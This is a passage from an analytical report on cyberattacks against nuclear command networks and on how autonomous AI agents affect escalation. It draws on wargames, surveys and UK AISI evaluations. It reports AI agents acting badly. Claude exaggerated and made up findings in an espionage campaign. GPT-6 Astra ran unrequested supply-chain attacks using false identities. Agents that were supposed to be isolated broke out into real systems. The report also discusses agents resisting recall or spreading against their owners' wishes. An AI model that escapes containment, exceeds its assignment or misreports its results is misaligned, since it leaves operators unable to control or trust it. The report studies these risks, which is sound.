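Fear had some effect on teams with both an exploit and a vulnerability, pushing them towards a cyberattack. One such team wrote that it had to assume its own NC3 was compromised and would therefore attack Other State's to "buy time". The vulnerability had seemed to discourage such attacks after the uprising, when about 45% of teams with only an exploit used it, compared with roughly half that share of teams that were also vulnerable. After the invasion, the vulnerable teams no longer showed this restraint.

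Schneider and colleagues also emphasise the danger in how teams tried to protect themselves. Some planned to delegate launch authority or automate retaliation, partly to convince Other State that disabling their NC3 would not prevent a response. One team that had both an exploit and a vulnerability authorised lower-level commanders to launch nuclear retaliation after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its NC3. Another would have announced that every nuclear site, including the submarines, could retaliate on its own authority if Our State suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war.

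These plans look much worse given that more than 80% of the teams with an exploit chose to attack the opponent's NC3 after the invasion. If their opponent had adopted the rule about successful attacks on its NC3, a cyberattack that players thought relatively safe could have set off nuclear retaliation. However, the evidence on delegation is less firm than the figures on nuclear use because it comes from the wording of individual plans.

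### What the game left out

The teams played without a live opponent. Each team wrote a plan and never learned how Other State responded, so a team that attacked Other State's command network did not have to deal with the consequences. The game therefore shows how tempting such an attack is, but not how a victim would react to one. Even the vulnerable teams had read only that an attack was possible, and none had to govern while cut off from its nuclear forces.

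The exploit was also unusually powerful. Earlier research had found that cyber operations rarely change how governments behave, so the researchers chose an extreme case. If a nearly decisive exploit had made no difference, they could have concluded that weaker ones would not either. It did make a difference, so the result does not show how much a realistic exploit would matter. The researchers acknowledge that an exploit this effective is unlikely unless the victim has a highly centralised command network with very few backups.

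The two states in the game were equally strong, but the most worrying cases often involve a weak nuclear state facing a much stronger one. When the researchers asked players how a stronger or weaker opponent would have changed their plans, at least 40% thought they would have used cyber operations more in either case. These answers are only players' expectations of what they would do, and are weak evidence of whether a government with a small arsenal would be as cautious as the vulnerable teams were.

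The game's largest omission is confusion. The handout plainly described the vulnerability, who could exploit it and what would happen. No team had to interpret a blank screen, decide whether to believe a missile warning or act on corrupted information. The game therefore does not test Cimbala's argument that cyber operations would deprive leaders of the understanding they need. It also cannot support or refute the later ranking in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, which puts attacks on trust in data above all others. The false alarms of the Cold War are better evidence on that question, even though no intruder caused them.

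Players also knew that no one would die, though they did pay attention. In an online version of the game, 97.5% of players answered questions about the scenario correctly, compared with 73% of respondents to a survey that used the same scenario.

### Two other sets of games

Schneider's *What War Games Tell Us About the Use of Cyber Weapons* reviews six wargames that the US Naval War College held between 2011 and 2016, with 150 to 200 American government experts and senior leaders as players. In five of the six, players launched cyberattacks only after conventional weapons had caused destruction. They were more willing to put systems on nuclear alert than to launch a cyberattack, and several feared that a cyberattack could "lead to nuclear war".

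None of the American teams retaliated for cyberattacks on their own side, even when the attacks were very large and the players knew who was responsible. One player explained, "this is cyber—it's different psychologically."

The two sets of results are hard to fully reconcile. In the Naval War College games, players had the United States' conventional superiority and could win without a cyberattack. In the International Crisis Wargame, the two states were evenly matched, and the exploit was the only advantage either could have. A leader's personality probably matters too. In the one exception among the six games, a leader with a high tolerance for risk began with cyberattacks on domestic and military targets, then launched a large conventional offensive.

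*Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) describes Tantalus, a game played against live opponents. Its data cover 394 games and 1,090 players. Each player chooses an action, receives any threats from the other players, and can then change the choice before carrying it out. This lets the researchers see when a threat has stopped an attack, which is almost impossible in real life.

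Threats worked about as well against planned cyberattacks as against conventional ones, but players facing a possible cyberattack made threats far less often. Some of the teams that attacked Other State's NC3 might therefore have held back if a live opponent had threatened them. A government would have to make the threat before the attack, though, and may see no reason to if it does not know about the exploit. Booth and Reddie do not report separate results for attacks on NC3, and they caution that players may not behave like real policymakers.

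### Why past cyber operations have rarely escalated

Governments have carried out cyber operations against each other for decades, and these operations have rarely escalated much. *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2019) cites a study by Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness of incidents between rival states from 2000 to 2014. In that study, rivals tended to respond only to minor incidents, and most exchanges that escalated remained low in severity.

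Borghard and Lonergan offer four reasons, one of which is that a government that wants to retaliate may not have access to a suitable target at that moment. It can attack easier targets instead, but these usually matter less.

The effects of a cyberattack are also limited. In 2015 an operation attributed to Russia cut off electricity to 225,000 Ukrainian customers, but only for several hours. Even long power cuts kill fewer people than most military attacks. Hurricane Sandy left more than 8.5 million people in the United States without power in 2012, some for weeks, and about 50 people died from long outages. In 2019, Borghard and Lonergan knew of no reported death caused directly by a cyberattack.

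A government with a powerful exploit has reasons to save it, since using it may end valuable espionage in the same network. A victim that lacks a good cyber response is unlikely to drop bombs over a temporary loss of data. Borghard and Lonergan found only two cases in which a state had answered a cyber operation with physical force: the American drone campaign against Islamic State in 2015 and an Israeli air strike on Hamas cyber operatives in 2019. Neither opponent was a state that could respond on a comparable scale.

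These difficulties slow the conflict. Each side has to find new ways into the other's networks, and investigators need time to establish who was responsible. Borghard and Lonergan think such pauses give leaders time to deliberate and look for a way to defuse the conflict.

Cyberattacks increased after Russia invaded Ukraine, but CSIS's *Cyber Operations during the Russo-Ukrainian War* concludes that Russia never launched the all-out cyber campaign some had expected. Attackers also have not always begun with cyber operations. Small Wars Journal (2026) compares three surprise attacks. Russia's cyberattacks came before its invasion and gave some warning of it. Hamas began its cyberattacks twelve minutes after its assault on Israel on 7 October 2023. In June 2025, Israel appears to have waited nearly a week after its first air strikes on Iran before launching any major cyberattack. As far as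 is publicly known, none of these cyber operations targeted a nuclear command network.

### How people react to cyberattacks

Survey experiments suggest that cyberattacks anger people less than physical attacks that do the same harm. In an experiment described in Good Authority, a political science publication, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked almost 1,100 Americans to read about an attack on the country's infrastructure, varying both the means of attack and the damage. When the attack killed thousands, 42% supported air strikes in response to a cyberattack, 55% after a conventional attack and 62% after a nuclear one.

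Kreps and Schneider suggest that people may struggle to imagine a cyberattack with mass casualties, or may find it less frightening without visible bombs, but the cause remains uncertain. *Responding to Uncertainty*, a later study of secrecy and support for retaliation, cites research in which cyberterrorism and conventional terrorism produced similar psychological responses. Support for air strikes was still substantial, at 42%. Leal and Musgrave (2023), in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, found that Americans generally preferred to answer a cyberattack in kind but became more willing to escalate as damage and casualties rose.

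The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) reports on another survey, in which 800 people chose how to respond to an international crisis. About 52% chose to reduce tensions, 30% preferred minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18% wanted a more aggressive offensive response.

Michael Fischerkeller, a researcher at the Institute for Defense Analyses, objects to how Jensen and Valeriano interpreted related research in 2019. Their participants said whether they wanted to escalate before seeing the available responses, and the researchers had decided in advance which cyber options counted as de-escalatory. In *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* (2021), he adds that this research shows how the people who choose a cyber operation see it, which may not be how the victim sees it.

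### Whether the evidence applies to nuclear command

Fischerkeller has a more basic objection to relying on past incidents. He found that the dataset of cyber disputes between rivals contained no crises, meaning events with high stakes, urgency and a real prospect of war. The lack of escalation in everyday competition is therefore weak evidence of what would happen in a crisis.

Healey and Jervis (2020) also expect the effect of cyber operations to depend on the situation. In fairly peaceful periods, these operations can relieve pressure by giving leaders a nonlethal way to act. The risks may change quickly as relations between the two states worsen.

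Borghard and Lonergan make a similar exception themselves. They expect the greatest danger when the stakes are high and at least one side wants to escalate, because a state without a good cyber option might turn to physical force.

NC3 networks are even harder to get into than a power company's, so attacks on them should be rarer. But the limited physical harm of past cyberattacks is a poor guide to how a nuclear-armed victim would react, because blocking launch orders threatens the state's ability to retaliate even though it kills nobody. Pauses are also less calming when a government cannot reach its missiles and does not know what will happen before the link returns.

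In War on the Rocks' *Cyber Signaling and Nuclear Deterrence*, Erica Lonergan and Keren Yarhi-Milo say they think a secret operation against NC3 is unlikely to cause escalation, because the victim would have to discover it at just the wrong time. They worry more about a visible operation, which civilian leaders might choose as a way to show resolve because it seems milder than a military strike. To be convincing, the operation would have to demonstrate a real effect on the opponent's nuclear systems, and the opponent could easily mistake that for the start of an attack. They conclude that findings about cyber operations calming a crisis "do not extend well to nuclear crises".

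The record of past cyber conflicts may also look reassuring partly because governments have chosen their targets carefully. If officials avoid disabling nuclear command networks for fear of war, the operations they carry out are those least likely to escalate. In the International Crisis Wargame, most teams with an exploit abandoned that caution once Other State had invaded.

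## What automated cyber weapons change

Past cyber conflicts stayed limited partly because each operation took a lot of skilled work. AI now does much of this work, which weakens the limits caused by a shortage of skilled people, but not necessarily those caused by isolated networks, untested weapons or fear of the consequences.

### From fixed rules to agents

The oldest automated cyber weapons follow fixed rules. The Morris worm of 1988, a program that copied itself from one computer to the next, infected about a tenth of the machines then on the internet. Stuxnet was far more sophisticated, but it also followed only instructions written in advance. Such code can spread further than its designers expect, but it can't change its plan to suit the systems it reaches.

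AI can assist a human operator by writing code or suggesting the next step, while the person decides what to do. An *AI cyber agent* instead plans and carries out an operation with little or no human direction. Given a goal, it tries something, looks at the result and tries something else, so its owners cannot list beforehand everything it might do.

In May 2026 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published a report on what it calls highly autonomous cyber-capable agents. According to Just Security, these agents would match sophisticated criminal groups and possibly intelligence agencies. They would have to work for weeks or months against well-defended networks without continuous supervision. No publicly known system has done that, but AI agents have come much closer since late 2025.

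### The record since 2025

In September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, detected an espionage campaign by a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) says the group used Claude to target roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and gave approval at a few points, such as before Claude moved from exploring a network to breaking in.

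Claude often exaggerated what it had found and occasionally made things up, so the operators had to check its results. The campaign was espionage against ordinary networks, and most of the attempts apparently failed. But the campaign shows that a state-sponsored group was willing to let AI run most of an operation, even using a foreign company's product when that company might notice.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests how far AI agents can get without human help by having them attack simulated networks. In April 2026 it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls a step up over earlier models. Attacking one simulated company network required 32 steps, which would take human professionals about 20 hours. BeInCrypto's *Claude Mythos Cracks 73% of Expert Cyber Tasks* reports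 AISI's finding that Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and the next-best model 16. According to The Decoder, a newer version of Mythos later solved a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had solved.

AISI then spent five months building a harder company network, called Zero Energy. It has no planted way in, and its design follows many recommended security practices. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models found routes through it without human help. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

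| Model | Simulated target | Complete successes | Median time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Small, weakly defended company network | 3 of 10 | not reported |
| Newer version of Mythos | Industrial control system | 3 of 10 | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (December 2026) | Zero Energy | none | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (December 2026) | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 finished runs | 42.6 hours, $429 |
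| GPT-6.2 Astra (December 2026) | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra beats this network at least 78% of the time. In the earlier bargaining example, a state needed to be more than 81% sure that its exploit would work before war made sense. An attacker might come close to that confidence if it could rehearse a dozen times on an exact copy of its rival's command network, but it is unlikely to have one.

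### What the tests leave out

AISI ran the Zero Energy tests with the models' safeguards against misuse switched off, so the results are a poor guide to what a member of the public could do, but a better guide to what a government might do with its own model.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists other conditions that made the task easier than a real operation. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no security staff watched the network or responded to the intrusion. One important Windows protection was off, the software lacked recent updates, and a setup mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was also small and had no real users. However, AISI thinks a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could have improved the results.

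A nuclear command network would present different problems. Zero Energy runs on widely used commercial software, which is covered extensively in the training data of any large AI model. Much of NC3 is old, custom-built and secret, so the training data would include far less about it. The models started with a connection to the target network, whereas an intruder trying to reach an isolated network must first get in through its suppliers, maintenance staff or another outside link.

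The models also had a different goal, which was to gain administrative control of one part of the network. A state that wanted to block launch orders would have to do so at a chosen time, without anyone noticing beforehand, and predict how officers would use their backups. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that the model scored 100% on simulated network attacks but only 52% on evading detection, about the same as its predecessor. An intruder that a defender would catch half the time is a poor choice for an operation that must stay secret for months. The model's abilities also did not extend to fully hardened targets.

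Agents have had other difficulties with long operations. A review of 111 studies, described in Markovic's *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (2026), found that agents lose track of what they have already gained as they move from one stage of an attack to the next. Many of those studies presumably used older models, and the Astra models evidently handled the problem on Zero Energy.

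None of this proves that nuclear networks are safe. Zero Energy is unusual in having no cloud services, which probably makes it more like a classified military network than like most companies' systems. New NC3 equipment also uses more standard software than the equipment it replaces. Even the old systems had flaws. Bruce Blair wrote that in the 1990s the United States found one that might have let outsiders send launch orders to its submarines in the Atlantic. A persistent AI agent could be good at finding such flaws, for either the network's owner or an opponent.

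### Speed

In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre considers it highly likely that AI will make hostile actors faster, more efficient and able to operate on a larger scale, but unlikely that it will fundamentally change their goals.

Faster cyber operations would mainly worsen the shortage of time in a crisis. An automated intrusion that took fifteen hours would be too slow to matter in the ten minutes a president might have to decide on a launch, but it would be quick compared with the thirteen days of deliberation during the Cuban missile crisis. A government that entered a crisis without access to its rival's military networks could try to gain it before the crisis ended. The rival's investigators might still need weeks to establish who had broken in and why.

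Fast agents could also reduce the pressure to use access before it disappears. If an agent could replace lost access within a few days, an officer could risk waiting.

Automation does not speed up human review as it does the rest of an operation. In one example from the campaign that Anthropic disclosed, Claude worked for one to four hours before an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next stage. Removing that approval would have shortened the stage by a seventh at most, so saving time was a weak reason to remove it. That reason gets stronger as the AI gets faster and review takes up a larger share of the time. A commander who fears acting too late might also keep the approval step but stop reading the agent's reports.

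The isolation of nuclear command and control systems from outside networks remains the main constraint on automated attacks. Even an agent that works a hundred times faster than a person has to wait for a supplier to deliver a component or for a technician to install an update.

### Many targets at once

Skilled teams are scarce, so states have had to choose which networks to attack. Copies of an AI agent can attack many networks at once, which weakens the protection that comes from having many sensors and several communication routes.

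In the earlier example, an intruder had a 20% chance of disabling each of ten independent sensors and had to disable at least six to blind the network, so the chance of success was about 0.6%. If a team of agents could raise the chance against each sensor to 50%, the chance of blinding the network would rise to about 38%. More effort against each sensor therefore has a disproportionate effect on a network that relies on having many sensors for its safety.

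Running more operations also increases the risk of accidents. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy expects cheaper operations to lead to more operations against military systems, and so to more chances of affecting a nuclear network by mistake. Suppose each operation against a conventional military network has a 0.5% chance of reaching a nuclear one. The chance that at least one does so is about 5% with ten operations and about 63% with 200.

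More intrusions also make discovery more likely. If a defender has a 10% chance of detecting each intrusion, it has a 96% chance of detecting at least one of thirty separate intrusions. The campaign against 30 organisations ended because its sustained activity led Anthropic to detect it. A government that wants to keep its intrusions secret therefore has a reason to limit their number. In a crisis, a rival that finds one agent in a warning network may assume that there are others, because it knows how easily the agent's owner could have copied it.

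Copying an attack still helps less against custom-built systems. An agent that has learned to disable one kind of commercial satellite terminal may be able to disable thousands of them, but it will have learned little about disabling a radar of which only three exist.

### Less need for skilled staff

Lindsay expected attacks on nuclear systems to come mostly from states with their own nuclear weapons, partly because such attacks would require so much skill and preparation. When that skill is easier to acquire, more actors could intrude, which increases the danger that a third party provokes a crisis between two nuclear powers.

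Anthropic concluded from the 2025 campaign that less experienced and less well-funded groups might now be able to carry out attacks on that scale. The attackers in that campaign had relied overwhelmingly on openly available tools rather than custom software. When many attackers use the same public tools and similar AI models, investigators have fewer distinctive traits to identify them by. An AI agent could also imitate another group's language and working hours more easily than a human team could.

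In the earlier example of foreign code found during a confrontation with Russia, there were three suspects and blaming Russia was right half the time. With ten suspects, it would be right only about 18% of the time.

Governments may also hand some of this work to companies. An essay in Just Security argues that the US administration is probably open to private firms running AI cyber operations on its behalf, possibly with agents that work for long periods. This would give the government more capacity, but it would put a company between a president who wants to halt an operation and the people who can stop it.

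Knowledge of the target remains scarce, because an AI agent can replace a programmer more easily than it can replace a spy who knows how a particular missile brigade confirms its orders. This scarcity does not prevent mistakes, since a group that knows little about a nuclear network is also the least likely to recognise that it has entered one.

### Going beyond the assignment

An agent may pursue its goal through systems its owner never meant it to touch. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model invented false identities and put malicious code into simulated open-source software projects. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means.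 In July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated for a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Automation makes an operation against a conventional network more likely to reach a nuclear one, and more likely to do damage if it does. Stuxnet was harmless outside its intended target, but an automated agent that strays into an unfamiliar network can study it and adapt. If the agent's instructions are to disrupt the enemy's bomber operations, it might reasonably infer that it should start with a command server shared by conventional and nuclear forces, even though the agent's owners had ordered their forces to leave nuclear systems alone.

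The government that owns the AI agent would then have trouble explaining what happened. It might not know where the agent had gone, and if it said the agent had misunderstood an order, other governments would find that hard to distinguish from a lie.

*Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, by Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, argues that AI agents for cyber operations are advancing faster than the means of controlling them. It calls this gap a "control deficit" and attributes it partly to technical weaknesses, insufficient governance and a lack of trust between operators and agents. Distrust is useful if it leads commanders to keep agents away from dangerous targets, but less so if they use the agents anyway because they expect the other side to do the same.

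Isolating military networks again provides some protection. The most capable models need large amounts of computing power, so an agent cut off from its data centre would have to rely on a smaller and probably less capable model. A fully independent agent that works inside an isolated military network is therefore harder to build than one that operates on the internet.

### Calling an agent back

A leader who accepts a compromise must be able to stop operations already under way. Designers of fixed malware can build in an end date, as they did with Stuxnet, which erased itself in 2012. They can also include an off switch, as some criminal malware does.

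An agent is harder to stop if its instructions have to reach it over a link, because fighting may cut the link or the victim may block it while trying to remove the agent. The owner could allow the agent to continue without contact, but this makes it harder to recall as well as more useful in war. An off switch also has to be protected from use by the victim, and from interference by the agent itself if stopping conflicts with its goal.

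Even a successful recall may not calm the other side. If A withdraws its agents from B's command network, B can't confirm that all of them have left. B may also find traces of the withdrawal and mistake them for preparations for an attack.

In the most serious case, an agent would spread, obtain its own computing power and keep operating against its owner's wishes. Timothy Dubber and Seth Lazar argue in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) that autonomous military agents create a credible path to catastrophe. Damage to civilian infrastructure would matter in a nuclear crisis even if it affected no warhead or command post, because the public might demand retaliation while the government responsible for the attack could not stop it.

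Early agents would probably struggle to keep running for long without help, because computing power costs money and comes from machines that somebody can switch off. A government can stop an agent that runs entirely on its own computers by turning them off, but this does not undo the harm already done or remove any code the agent has left in the victim's network.

### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

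In the Foreign Affairs essay *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025), Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani consider how AI might help an attacker find hidden submarines and mobile missiles, disable the command network or intercept the missiles that survive. They still expect deterrence to endure, because the attacker would need almost complete success against an opponent that can also adapt.

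The examples in earlier sections support this for large arsenals. To have an 81% chance of blocking all three independent routes for a launch order, an attacker needed a 93% chance of blocking each one. AI can make each attempt more likely to succeed by searching for more weaknesses. But the attacker still can't know whether the attempts will work together on the day, because that depends on people and equipment it has never been able to test. Even if they did, the attack would only delay the order, and submarines at sea would still be hard to find when the delay ended.

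A small land-based nuclear force that relies on one or two command links is in more danger. Its leaders may also fear AI attacks before AI can carry them out. They cannot inspect their rival's best models, but they can read that a commercial model broke into a hardened network for $168.

The attacker may make the opposite mistake and overestimate its own weapon. This was the main danger in the International Crisis Wargame, where confidence in an exploit encouraged nuclear use more than fear of one did. An agent that exaggerates its results would add to this overconfidence. Suppose a hidden exploit has a 50% chance of working. The agent that prepared it always reports success when the exploit works, and reports success half the time when it doesn't. After a favourable report, the chance that the exploit works is about 67%, but a leader who trusted the report completely would think it was 100%.

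### Finding the weaknesses first

Defenders can use the same abilities to fix the weaknesses that attackers need. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to find thousands of previously unknown flaws in important software, including every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic later reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the head of the NCSC planned to say that the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand flaws in its core in a month.

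The planned speech also warned that attackers can now find and exploit old flaws "at a scale that was once unimaginable". Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, has argued that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. In a nuclear network, this is because a defender's agent that installs one bad repair might disconnect a missile field, while an attacker's agent can fail a hundred times with little consequence. Engineers have to test and certify each change, and they can't switch off a warning centre while they do so.

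A government has one advantage over intruders because it owns the system. It can give an AI model the designs and source code of its command network and have it look for flaws on an exact copy, while an attacker has to work from stolen fragments. This advantage is greatest for custom-built equipment, which hardly any outsiders have studied. But to use this advantage, the government has to let an AI system read some of the state's most sensitive secrets.

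Faster repairs can weaken or strengthen the incentive to attack early. In the earlier example, an intruder had a 48% chance of keeping its access for a week. If AI searches by the defender raised the daily risk of losing access from 10% to 25%, that chance would fall to 13%. A cautious leader may conclude that the exploit is too unreliable to support a war plan, but a leader who already expects war may decide to use it immediately, before losing access.

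*Formal verification* could provide a more lasting defence. It means proving mathematically that a program meets an exact specification for every input the proof covers, whereas ordinary testing checks only some inputs. Writing these proofs used to take experts years, which limited the method to small and critical programs, but AI now does much of the proof-writing. Proving that a launch-control program never accepts an order without the right codes would rule out a whole class of attacks, including ones that testers had not thought of.

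A proof shows only that a program meets its specification. It gives no protection if the specification omits something, if the hardware is faulty or if a person with valid codes misuses them. It also doesn't show that the incoming data are true, so a perfectly verified warning program would still pass on a false radar report. Verification therefore helps more with forged orders and broken links than with the deception that Schneider and Cimbala consider most dangerous.

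### AI that assesses the warning

AI could help detect deception by comparing data from all the sensors at once. A program could take seconds to make the comparisons that exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. It could also make many others, such as checking whether each reported missile follows a physically possible path and whether the right radars detected it at the right times. To deceive such a program, an intruder would have to falsify many reports and make them consistent with one another.

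In the earlier two-sensor example, where there was a 1% chance that an intruder would make both sensors report an attack, a double alarm was real only about 8% of the time. Suppose an AI check rejects 90% of false double alarms, but also wrongly rejects 5% of real ones, which officers would then dismiss. About 46% of the double alarms that pass the check would be real. That is a large improvement, but an alarm that passed would still be about as likely to be false as real.

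Now suppose the intruder has studied the AI check and gets past it half the time. The share of real attacks among the alarms that pass drops to about 15%. Officers who don't know this will still believe the figure is 46%, and they will be more confident in false data than they should be because a sophisticated system appears to have confirmed the attack.

It is hard to keep an automated warning system from seeming more reliable than it is, because nobody can train or test it on real nuclear attacks. Developers have to use simulations, old missile tests and false alarms, so the system may be least reliable in the situation it was built for. A confidence score of 97% would look like a tested measure of its accuracy but would rest largely on its designers' guesses about how an enemy would attack. The system might also learn what is normal for an opponent's forces in peacetime and then judge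 nearly everything in a crisis to be abnormal, as Cimbala fears human analysts will.

Time pressure makes it harder to question the AI's assessment. Petrov had minutes to reason that five missiles made no sense as a first strike. An officer who receives a finished conclusion, with the number of missiles, their targets and the time remaining, has less information on which to base such doubts. The officer would also be personally responsible for overruling the system. The same pressures apply to an all-clear. If the AI reports that a blank radar is only a fault, the staff may stop looking for another explanation.

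A program that displays only a single verdict hides the kind of disagreements between sensors that exposed earlier false alarms. These are easier to find if the program points out which sensors disagree and leaves the original data where people can check them. Direct lines like those that bypassed NORAD in 1979 would also help reveal disagreements if an AI system were at the hub, as long as the officers at the other end were not looking at the same model's output.

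## Keeping escalation under control

*Escalation control* is the ability of the two sides to limit a conflict and end it. Accurate warning alone cannot end a crisis or a war. Leaders must also be able to communicate with their own forces, each side must believe what the other tells it, and both must be able to stop operations already under way.

Suppose two governments agree at noon to stop firing at six. Each has to get the order to every unit and find out which units received it. If a missile brigade that has lost contact fires at seven, the other government has to decide whether the enemy broke the agreement or couldn't reach the brigade. It might be more forgiving if it already knew the brigade was out of contact, but few governments would admit this to an enemy. A cyber operation still running at seven would raise the same doubt, and the government responsible might truthfully say that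 it cannot stop the AI agent carrying it out.

### Attacking a network and needing it to work

Cimbala expects cyber operations to make a war much harder to stop once someone has used a nuclear weapon. Leaders might not know who fired it, or even whether the explosion was nuclear, since the seismic signal from a large bunker-buster bomb can resemble that of a small warhead from a distance. Negotiators would have to get their own militaries to stand down and return nuclear launchers to places that are secure but visible to the other side. NATO's negotiators would also have to keep the allied governments together.

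In a crisis, each side would want to break into the other's networks to learn whether the enemy is about to use nuclear weapons and, if possible, to obstruct it. Each would also want the enemy's leaders to receive and believe a message that it prefers to de-escalate, will do so if they do too, and knows that events may soon get out of control. Cimbala accepts that governments could in theory give up the intrusions that interfere with such a message, but he doubts that they would, because their militaries need the information.

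Suppose state B thinks state A is equally likely to want to stop fighting or to be preparing an attack. A government that wants to stop would say so 90% of the time, and one preparing an attack would falsely say so 30% of the time. If A says it wants to stop, B should put the chance that it is sincere at 75%. But suppose B has just found A's code in its warning network, and now thinks an attacker this well prepared would send the false message 80% of the time. The same message then raises the chance only from 50% to 53%.

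Espionage can also help end a war. An intruder reading B's orders may be the first person in A's government to learn that B is standing down. But if B finds the intruder, it will not know that the purpose was to look for signs of this.

Cimbala suggests a direct link between the American and Russian cyber commands. Officers on either side could tell the other that a piece of code was theirs and that they had stopped using it. Doing so would reveal a secret operation, and the other side might not believe them.

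### Why cyberattacks make poor signals

A government might use a cyberattack to signal resolve without killing anyone. For this to work, the opponent has to notice the attack, know who carried it out and understand what will happen next. But an opponent whose radar screen goes blank could take it as a warning to stop or face worse, or as the start of a larger attack. Officers have long practice in interpreting troop movements, but states have barely started to develop a shared understanding of how to infer intentions from cyber operations.

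Erica Lonergan and Keren Yarhi-Milo explain in War on the Rocks why leaders may try it anyway. Civilian officials in several US administrations have described cyber operations as a way to influence an opponent's thinking. Chris Inglis, the first National Cyber Director, wanted opponents to know they had "felt the hand of whomever". Military commanders talk more about disrupting an opponent's operations. Civilians usually know less about the technical limits, may lack clearance for the details and cannot easily picture the effects. Lonergan and Yarhi-Milo compare this with July 1914, when civilian leaders treated mobilisation as a diplomatic tool while officers saw it as preparation for imminent war. Their modern evidence is mostly public remarks, which are a weak guide to what the same officials would choose in a nuclear crisis.

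In March 2022 a hacking group affiliated with Anonymous, a loose network of activists, claimed to have shut down the control centre of Russia's space agency. Russia denied this but warned that a cyberattack on its satellites would justify war. If the denial was true, Russia made this threat in response to a false claim.

States have sometimes used cyber operations to calm a crisis, but only under narrow conditions and not during a conventional war involving nuclear powers. Fischerkeller also doubts that cyber operations offer leaders a reliable way out of a militarised crisis.

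Lonergan and Yarhi-Milo wanted the United States to tell Russia which cyber operations it would not carry out, such as disrupting early-warning satellites, just as President Biden had already ruled out sending American troops to Ukraine. The government could make such a statement publicly or pass it through an ally. An opponent may not believe the statement, but unlike an attack, it cannot be mistaken for the start of a war.

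### Eight remedies compared

Specialists have proposed many ways to reduce these dangers. The table compares eight of them.

| Remedy | Danger it reduces | Main cost | Can an opponent check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior approval for operations near NC3 | An agency causes a crisis its leaders did not foresee | Delay and some lost intelligence | No |
| Pledge not to attack NC3 | Fear of losing the ability to retaliate | A military option in wartime | Rarely, because spying tools can look like weapons |
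| Pledge that also covers espionage | Spying mistaken for an attack | A source of warning | Partly, by finding intruders |
| Ban on using AI agents against NC3 | Operations that nobody can predict or recall | Speed and scale | Hardly at all |
| Separate nuclear and conventional systems | Conventional attacks that damage nuclear systems | Money, and clearer targets | Partly |
| Dispersed and diverse networks | One intrusion that disables or corrupts everything | Money and complexity | Partly |
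| Fail-safe reviews | Undiscovered weaknesses at home | Time, and wider access to secrets | No |
| Crisis links that survive disruption | Messages that do not arrive or look forged | Money and upkeep | Yes, by using them |

### Approval from the top

Acton thinks the president should personally decide on any American cyber operation that would directly affect another country's nuclear forces or command systems. Planners should offer at least two options, one of which leaves those systems alone. Analysts who study foreign leaders should help assess the risk, because the people who plan cyber operations generally aren't trained to judge how threatening an opponent would find an operation.

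A government can vet its own cyber operations alone and in secret. The most detailed joint study of the subject is *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Perkovich, Levite et al., 2021), by American and Chinese specialists convened by the Carnegie Endowment and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies. It recommends checking an operation's foreign-policy risks, technical side effects, chain of command, legality and likely damage to intelligence gathering if the opponent discovers it. *How Cyber Ops Increase the Risk of Accidental Nuclear War* (Perkovich and Levite, 2021) adds that neither China nor the United States needs to wait for the other before acting.

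The president can stop only the operations that are sent to him for review. If ten of the 200 operations an agency proposes in a year could affect NC3, and its staff recognise only six of those ten, the other four go ahead without presidential review. Requiring the president's approval also doesn't guarantee caution. In the wargame run by Schneider and colleagues, players acting as a national cabinet readily attacked NC3 after an invasion.

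Just Security recommends executive-level authorisation and a written risk assessment for high-risk operations by highly autonomous AI agents, much as the United States already requires for covert action. But this approval would be less informed than approval of a human team's plan, because a president might approve an agent's goal without knowing even roughly what the agent will do.

Acton also proposes that states assure each other that only a head of state or government can authorise operations against NC3. This might calm a government that fears a reckless agency on the other side. It could also make a discovered intrusion more alarming, because the victim would have reason to think that the opposing leader had ordered it.

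### A pledge to leave NC3 alone

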